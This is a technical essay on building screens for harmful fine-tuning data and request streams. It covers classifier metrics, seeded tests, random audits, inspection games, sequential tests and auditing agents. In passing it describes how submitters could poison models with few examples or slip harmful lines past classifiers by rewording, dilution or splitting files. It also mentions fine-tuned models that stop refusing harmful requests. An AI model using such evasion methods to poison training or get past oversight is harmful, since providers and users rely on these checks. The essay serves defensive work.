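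OpenAI's sheet gives an AUPRC of 0.747 for advice on illicit acts. This score summarizes precision and recall across all cut-offs, so it doesn't mean that the model catches 74.7% of such advice. The model might catch nearly all of it at a low cut-off, with many false alarms, or less than half at a high one. The sheet doesn't give the sensitivity or false positive rate at any cut-off, so nobody can calculate a screen's miss rate from these figures.

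Precision also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. If 20% of the items are harmful, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 95%. In the file with 50 harmful lines among 100,000, the same classifier has a precision of less than 4%. AUPRC is also hard to compare across categories, because a classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the harmful share of the test set. Threatening harassment may have the lowest AUPRC partly because it was rare in the test data.

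None of the classifier's categories covers insecure code or subtly wrong medical advice, both of which have produced emergent misalignment. The classifier probably catches almost none of these examples, however well it scores on hate or violence.

OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrated the model's scores to reflect how likely a text is to match a category. If that held for a customer's file, about 30% of the lines with a score of 0.3 would be harmful. But calibration depends on the mix of text, so the scores will tend to be too high in a file with a much smaller share of harmful lines than the calibration data.

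Tests that report misses and false alarms separately are more useful for designing a screen. On short inputs, Kramár and colleagues' probes missed about 9% to 15% of attacks, and Chen and colleagues' guard models missed about 24% of harmful texts. The 80% in the worked example is therefore realistic for short, recognisable harmful text, but isn't a safe assumption for anything else.

### Measuring sensitivity with seeded items

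A provider can test its screen by seeding the input with lines it already knows are harmful and counting how many the screen misses. Maisano and colleagues list a similar method, inspecting training items of known quality, as one way to estimate an inspector's error rates.

If the screen misses each seed with probability q, independently, the chance of no misses in m seeds is (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest miss probability that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

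q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Green mentions the same approximation, known as the rule of three, for sample sizes. If a screen catches all 30 seeds, the provider can be 95% confident that the screen misses at most about 10% of lines like them. With 300 seeds, the bound is 1%.

The bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/m if the screen misses one seed and 7.8/m if it misses three. If it misses 20 of 100 seeds, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 80%, but the provider can be 95% confident only that it is at least 72%. Using 72% in Sergeant's formula raises the sample size needed when 50 of 100,000 lines are harmful from 7,270 to about 8,100.

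Each kind of harm needs its own seeds, because a good result on violent text is no evidence that the classifier catches harmful medical advice. For a 1% bound in each of OpenAI's 13 categories, a provider would need 300 seeds per category, or 3,900 in all. But each bound would have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be almost half. To be 95% confident in all 13 bounds at once, the provider would need to use about 5.6/m instead of 3/m, or around 560 seeds per category.

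The seeds have to go through the screen exactly as customers' lines do, in the same format and mixed in with ordinary data. If reviewers can tell which lines are seeds, the test measures how they behave when they know someone is checking. The provider also has to remove every seed before training, or the test would poison the model. Once developers have used a set of seeds to improve the classifier, they need new seeds to measure it.

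The rule of three bounds the miss rate only for harmful lines like the seeds. A provider can extend the bound's coverage by asking specialists to write seeds that are hard to recognise, but 300 seeds of familiar kinds give no bound on the classifier's sensitivity to a kind nobody thought of. Near-copies among the seeds also make the bound look tighter than it should. Three hundred rewordings of ten harmful requests may amount to little more than ten independent seeds, and catching all ten would bound the miss rate at about 26% instead of 1%.

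## How can a screen be built whose miss rate is bounded?

A provider can bound the miss rate by scanning the whole file with a classifier, then having people review every flagged line and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Because of the random sample, the bound holds even if the classifier recognises none of the harmful lines. Reviewing that sample also takes the most work. If ten lines in a file of 50,000 are harmful, reviewers may have to read more than a quarter of the file to find at least one of them.

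### A screen for 50,000 examples

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign lines, and a reviewer recognises 95% of the harmful lines they read. The provider can build the screen in six steps:

1. Choose the tolerable count D, the smallest number of harmful lines that the screen is designed to catch, and the highest acceptable miss rate (5% here).
2. Fix the classifier, its cut-off and the size of the audit, and store the customer's file so that nobody can change it.
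3. Scan all 50,000 lines. If the file is mostly benign, this flags about 500 lines and leaves about 49,500 unflagged.
4. Review every flagged line.
5. If the reviewers have found nothing, draw a random sample of the unflagged lines and review those too. This is the audit.
6. Reject the whole file if the reviewers confirm even one severely harmful line.

The right D depends on the harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a simple backdoor from as few as 20 poisoned examples, so halving this number for safety gives D = 10. No malicious tool-call backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so D = 250 would leave a threefold margin for behaviours that are equally hard to teach. The margin has to allow for larger models, several passes over the file and unusually influential examples. Nobody has measured how large it should be, so a factor of two or three is a judgement.

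### With and without a working classifier

Suppose the classifier flags each harmful line with 70% probability, independently of the others. The reviewers then catch a given harmful line through the scan 66.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.95). The probability that the scan and review miss all ten harmful lines is 0.335^10, or about 0.00002, even before the audit.

Now suppose the classifier catches none of them, perhaps because they contain subtly wrong medical advice and it has no category for that. The audit has to do all the work. If reviewers read a fraction f of the unflagged lines and recognise 95% of the harmful ones, Sergeant's formula gives:

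miss rate ≈ (1 − 0.95 × f)^D

For a 5% miss rate, f has to be about 27% when D is 10 and 1.3% when D is 250.

With D = 10, the provider can state each guarantee in one sentence:

- **Scan and review:** If the classifier flags each harmful line with at least 70% probability, the reviewers recognise at least 95% of those, and all these errors are independent, a file with ten or more harmful lines passes at most about twice in 100,000 times.
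- **Audit:** If the reviewers recognise each harmful line they read with at least 95% probability, independently, and the provider draws the audit at random after storing the file, a file with ten or more harmful lines passes at most 5% of the time, whatever the classifier does.

The 5% figure is the safer one to promise. The much smaller figure assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, and a submitter can break that assumption by choosing lines of a kind the classifier tends to miss. The audit's guarantee still holds in that case. It also holds if the classifier catches only some harmful lines, because a flagged line always goes to a reviewer.

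The audit still depends on how reliably the reviewers recognise harmful lines. If they recognise only 60% of subtly harmful lines instead of 95%, and there are ten such lines, the 27% audit misses all ten about 17% of the time.

### What the audit costs

The table assumes 30 seconds of review per line and includes the 500 flagged lines. The last column is for a file with only ten harmful lines, none of which the classifier catches.

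| Tolerable count (D) | Unflagged lines to audit | Review time for a clean file | Chance that ten harmful lines pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,489 | 117 hours | 5% |
| 50 | 3,031 | 29 hours | 55% |
| 250 | 621 | 9 hours | 89% |

At an assumed $30 an hour, the review would cost about $3,500 for D = 10 and $280 for D = 250. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, paid OpenAI an average of $120 per fine-tuning job. Training on 50,000 examples would usually cost more than that, but probably still less than human review at D = 10.

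A language model could do most of the reviewing. At one cent a line, also an assumed price, it would read the flagged lines and the D = 10 audit for about $140. The provider would first have to measure the model's sensitivity on lines that the classifier misses, because the model may miss them too. The provider could also run the large audit only on jobs where a few examples do the most damage, such as those with a high learning rate.

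### Why a clever audit can't be much smaller

Reviewing only the flagged lines, however carefully, gives no useful upper limit on how many harmful lines the classifier missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves this by comparing two files with identical flagged lines. Every unflagged line is benign in one file and harmful in the other. A reviewer who reads only flagged lines would have to report the same limit for both files, and for that limit to hold in the second file, it must be at least the size of the entire unflagged pool.

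The paper also proves a minimum size for the audit. Take any procedure that passes a clean pool of N₀ unflagged lines after reading T of them, and suppose someone replaces m random lines with harmful ones. Unless the reviewers happen to read one of the m, they find exactly what they found before and pass the pool. Their chance of reading at least one is no more than m × T/N₀, so T can't be much smaller than N₀/m. The exact result is:

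average T ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

Here δ is the allowed chance of passing a pool with m harmful lines, and β is the allowed chance of failing to pass a clean one. With 49,500 unflagged lines, m = 10 and both chances at 5%, reviewers must read at least 4,455 lines on average in any valid audit. In a simple random audit, perfect reviewers would read 12,814. Even an audit that chooses each line based on earlier findings could therefore save at most about two-thirds of the reading.

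This is a worst-case result. A provider that knows where harmful lines usually occur can often find them sooner, but it can't guarantee this against a submitter who puts them elsewhere.

Each miss that reviewers find in the audit raises the upper limit on the total number of misses. In the paper's example, reviewers read 300 of 70,000 unflagged sentences. If they find no relevant sentences, they can be 97.5% confident that the classifier missed at most 853. If they find one, the limit rises to 1,287, and if they find two, it rises to 1,668.

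An audit of fixed size gets weaker as the file grows, just as a proportion threshold does. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, measured this on collections of factual claims. Half the collections contained two false claims and the rest contained none. They checked five claims in each collection. When they enlarged the collections from 10 claims to 80 by adding true ones, the share of bad collections that passed rose from 22% to 88%. The chance that a collection that passed was reliable fell from 82% to 53%, barely above the 50% chance before any check. To keep that chance at 80% or more, they would have needed to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80.

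### Why the classifier has to be fixed first

The audit's guarantee holds only if the provider settles on the classifier before seeing the audit's findings. Suppose reviewers read 621 unflagged lines and find two harmful ones, both in Welsh. The provider then adjusts the classifier to flag Welsh text, which removes those two lines from the unflagged pool. The other 619 audited lines are benign, so the new classifier appears to pass.

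A provider can use an audit's findings to redesign its classifier, but it needs a fresh random sample to audit the new one. If it reused the old sample, it could make any audit look clean, however many harmful lines remained in the parts of the pool that nobody had read. According to *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits*, even whether an audit passed or failed counts as information that the provider can't reuse. The provider can look at the classifier's scores before it draws the sample, because they don't reveal which unflagged lines are really harmful.

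The provider has to set the size of the audit beforehand for the same reason. If it stopped early whenever the first few hundred lines looked clean, its miss rate would be higher than it claimed.

### Submitters who adapt

A submitter who knows about the screen will try to work around it. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who checks whether another party obeys the rules, and who wants to deter violations or, failing that, detect them as surely and as early as possible.

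In the simplest version, set out in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector decides whether to inspect and the other party decides whether to violate. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, so some violations always occur. If the other party never violated, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and then the other party would gain by violating.

The inspector does better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. If the inspector commits to the right random strategy, the other party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. A provider with a monthly review budget should therefore make sure the budget never runs out, since submitters could wait until it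 does.

So the provider can publish D and the audited fraction, as long as nobody can predict which lines it will draw. Suppose a submitter gains G if a bad file passes and loses L if the provider catches it. With a 95% chance of detection, the submitter comes out ahead on average only if G is more than 19 times L. This strongly deters a submitter who would lose a valuable business account, but only weakly deters one who can open another account for a few dollars.

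#### Files with several parts

A submitter might put all the harmful lines in one small part of the file, such as a single language. *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in border inspections of plants from several growers. It proves that splitting the sample in proportion to the size of each part gives at least the intended chance of detection, wherever the contamination is. Inspectors would take, for example, 400 units from a shipment of 20,000 and 200 from a shipment of 10,000. Even a split of 395 and 205 can fall slightly short of the intended chance for some arrangements of the contamination.

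If reviewers recognise a smaller share of the harmful lines in one part of the data, they have to sample that part more heavily. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged lines are in English, where reviewers recognise 95% of harmful lines, and 9,500 are in languages where they recognise only 60%. For D = 10, the provider would audit 27% of the English lines and 43% of the others, or about 15,000 in total. Each harmful line then has the same 26% chance of being found in either part.

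Lane and colleagues stress that inspectors must reject the whole consignment if they find one contaminated item. They have not checked the parts where they found nothing thoroughly enough to pass those parts separately.

#### Counting across files

The same rule stops a submitter from gaining by spreading harmful lines across files. Suppose ten files each contain one harmful line, the classifier catches none of them, and the provider audits 27% of every file. If the provider rejected only the files in which it found a harmful line, about seven of the ten lines would get through on average.

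The provider therefore needs a running record for each submitter, covering every file used to train the same model and every account the provider can link to the same person. When reviewers confirm a severe line, the provider should reject the current file, withdraw models trained on the submitter's earlier files, and review those files in full.

The provider can record milder findings as a running total across all files. One harmful line found in a 27% audit represents about four in the unflagged pool, so the provider should add four to the total. It can then act when the total reaches the tolerable count, even if no single file looked serious.

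#### Adjusting the audit to the submitter's history

The International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022) has a procedure that could suit mild findings. The inspector accepts a batch if the first sample has no defects, rejects it if there are many, and draws a second sample if the number is in between. This saves work on very good and very bad batches. The standard expresses its tolerance as a percentage, so a provider would have to recalculate it as D/N for each file.

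ISO also lets inspectors use smaller samples for parties they trust, based largely on earlier inspections. This is risky when the submitter may be an adversary, who could earn trust by submitting a few clean files. Suppose the classifier missed ten harmful lines. If a good record reduced the audit from 27% to 10% of unflagged lines, the chance that the audit also missed all ten would rise from 5% to 37%. It is safer to use the full audit as the minimum and inspect more after finding a harmful line, up to every line of the submitter's next few files.

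#### Rewording

A provider can also measure how easily rewording defeats its classifier. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* describes a test in which the provider takes a random sample of known harmful items and generates variants of each by a method chosen in advance, such as a particular paraphrasing model. The provider then counts the items with at least one variant that the classifier misses. If there are none among 300 items, it can be 97.5% confident that the rate of such items is at most 1.2%. This bound covers only rewordings produced by that method, and a determined submitter may use another.

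### Streams of requests

Requests to a deployed model arrive one after another, so the provider can't sample from a finished file. It can instead review each unflagged request with the same probability f, using a separate random draw each time. An account's chance of making D harmful requests without a finding is again (1 − 0.95 × f)^D. This bound holds no matter when the provider looks at the results or how many harmless requests the account makes. The review limits how long an abusive account can continue, but doesn't prevent the first harmful answer.

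An ordinary significance test of an account's harmful share assumes that the provider chose the sample size in advance. A provider that instead repeats the test after every request and stops at the first significant result will eventually wrongly flag an account whose harmful share is exactly at the limit. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a test that remains valid no matter when the tester stops.

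The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the account is innocent. Suppose the provider wants to know whether more than 1% of an account's requests are harmful, and suspects that the true figure is 5%:

1. The provider starts with an imaginary $1 and reviews randomly chosen requests.
2. After each harmful request, it multiplies the money by 5 (0.05/0.01).
3. After each benign request, it multiplies the money by 0.96 (0.95/0.99).
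4. It suspends the account if the money ever reaches $20.

If exactly 1% of the requests are harmful, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96, or 1, so the provider breaks even on average. If fewer are harmful, it loses money on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. Two harmful requests among the first seven are enough to reach $20, as are three among the first 47. If 5% of the requests are harmful, the provider needs to review fewer than 100 on average to reach $20.

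This multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which Abraham Wald used for sequential testing in 1945. The test depends on the share of an account's requests that are harmful, so an account can defeat it by adding enough harmless requests to keep that share below 1%. A provider should therefore use the test alongside the count-based audit.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to divide reviewers' time across a stream of decisions. Reviewers check every decision in which the AI judge's confidence is below a threshold, and spot-check the rest at random. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so reviewers see more of the later decisions. If reviewers find an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. With a 5% spot-check rate and a target of letting 10% of errors escape, the rise is 170 times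 as large as the fall.

The method keeps the share of errors that escape review close to the target, even if an adversary controls the stream and the confidence scores are poor. But the gap from the target is only guaranteed to be at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the size of the threshold's steps, γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors. If η and γ are both 0.05, the gap is at most four percentage points with 1,000 errors. With 40 errors the limit is 100 points, so the method guarantees nothing when harmful items are rare.

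For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues suggest limiting escaped errors as a share of all decisions. This has the same weakness as a proportion threshold, since a 0.1% limit would allow up to 1,000 harmful requests in a million. They tested their main method on two sets of model responses, of which 30% and 21% were unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic. The share that escaped was close to the target on the first set and slightly above it for two of their three algorithms on the second. They assume that reviewers are always right.

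### Testing the whole file and the trained model

Some harmful training files contain no line that a reviewer would recognise as harmful. To catch these, the provider has to look for patterns across the file and test the trained model. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent to do this. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, investigates a fine-tuning job with software tools and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10.

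They ran it 20 times on each of 13 fine-tuned OpenAI models, eight trained on adversarial data and five on benign data. The table shows how often it caught the adversarial models when the threshold was set to allow at most 1% false alarms.

| What the agent could use | Adversarial models caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after training | 1.4% |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% |
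| Individual training examples | 23.1% |
| Questions, examples and a harmful-request test adapted to the file | 47.7% |
| All of those and a summary of the whole file | 4.2% |
| All of those and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The best result is useful but far from a guarantee, and the 4.2% shows how uncertain these numbers are. Each setup had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false alarm rate allows only one false alarm, and one or two unusual scores can move the cut-off a long way. With 5% false alarms allowed, the last two setups both caught about 60%. Newer models would probably do better.

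Reading the training data helped because the agent could then write test questions that resembled it. Most of the adversarial models misbehaved only on such questions, and looked fairly safe when asked ordinary harmful ones.

In one diluted file, ten of 1,000 examples were harmful. The agent usually missed the ten when it looked at only a few individual examples, but could find them after other models had summarised every part of the file. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the ten, although it flagged about 11% of the benign dataset that supplied the other 990, so a screen that counted flags would have counted only benign examples.

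An audit with the questions and individual examples cost about $1, less than 1% of the average training job. An eleventh agent given the reports from ten audits caught 49.4% with no false alarms, while one agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. When audits did raise false alarms, some had a reasonable basis. For example, a model trained on harmless Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests.

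People or agents who test a trained model usually choose each question after seeing the last answer. Zhou and colleagues' betting method allows for this, and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. They warn that finding a failure is much stronger evidence than finding none. Only if the tester was good enough to find any serious failure does passing the test show that the model is safe.

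### When miss rates can be multiplied

A provider can multiply the miss rates of successive checks only if it measures each check on items that the earlier ones missed. For two checks, the rule is:

overall miss rate = miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second on what the first missed

Suppose a provider rejects a file if either a classifier or an auditing agent flags it. The classifier misses 30% of harmful files and the agent misses 44%. If their errors are independent, about 13% of harmful files get past both checks. If the agent misses every harmful file that the classifier misses, 30% get past both. The combined miss rate can't be higher than that of the better check, so without further measurements the provider can claim only that it is at most 30%.

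Egler and colleagues' result is close to the measurement the rule needs, because they chose adversarial files that could get past moderation. The agent failed in 44% of its audits of models trained on these files. Multiplying this rate by a classifier's miss rate from another test set would count the classifier's effect twice. The random audit's 5% guarantee doesn't cover such files, since reviewers can't confirm that a line is harmful if it looks harmless on its own.

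The audit, by contrast, selects lines at random, so a line's chance of being selected doesn't depend on how hard it is to recognise. The provider can therefore multiply the audited fraction by the reviewers' sensitivity, provided it measured that sensitivity on lines the classifier had missed.

Measuring later checks separately takes many test items. If a classifier catches 210 of 300 known harmful lines, only 90 are left to test the next check. Even if that check catches all 90, the provider can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 3.3% of the harmful lines that reach it. Sending all 300 through the full screen and counting the final misses gives a tighter bound on the overall miss rate, about 1% if none escape. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* recommends this full-screen test for the overall guarantee and separate measurements to show how much each check contributes.

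### Privacy and wrongly rejected files

A hospital or law firm may object to strangers reading 13,489 lines of its records. A model can do the first reading, so people see only the lines it marks as harmful, and software can remove names beforehand. Both measures could lower sensitivity, so the provider has to test the screen with them in place. If a customer won't let anyone read its records, the provider can still run a classifier and test the trained model, but it shouldn't promise a 5% miss rate.

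Rejecting a file over a single line also makes reviewers' false alarms much more serious. The chapter *Attributes Sampling* in Avenhaus and Canty's book on verifying treaties, *Compliance Quantified* (1996), treats certifying legal behaviour as no less important than detecting violations. The sampling method it describes assumes there are no false alarms because violations are unmistakable, which is rarely true of harmful text.

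Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms one benign line in 1,000 as harmful. For D = 10, reviewers would read about 14,000 lines of a clean file and wrongly confirm about 14, so the provider would reject practically every honest customer. Even with the smaller audit for D = 250, the provider would reject about two-thirds of clean files.

A second reviewer can prevent most wrongful rejections. If two people have to confirm a line and their errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to one in a million, and the provider wrongly rejects only about 1.5% of clean files at D = 10. Sensitivity falls from 95% to about 90%, so the audit has to grow from 27% to 29% of the unflagged lines. The second reviewer adds little work because they read only the lines the first has marked. In practice, their errors will overlap on ambiguous lines, so the real rate of wrongful rejection will be higher.

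It helps with those lines to have a written definition of "severe" and to let customers declare sensitive material before they submit it. A customer whose file fails should also be able to contest the line that caused the rejection. The provider can ask new reviewers to judge that line again, but it shouldn't draw a new sample, because that would give a bad file another chance to pass.
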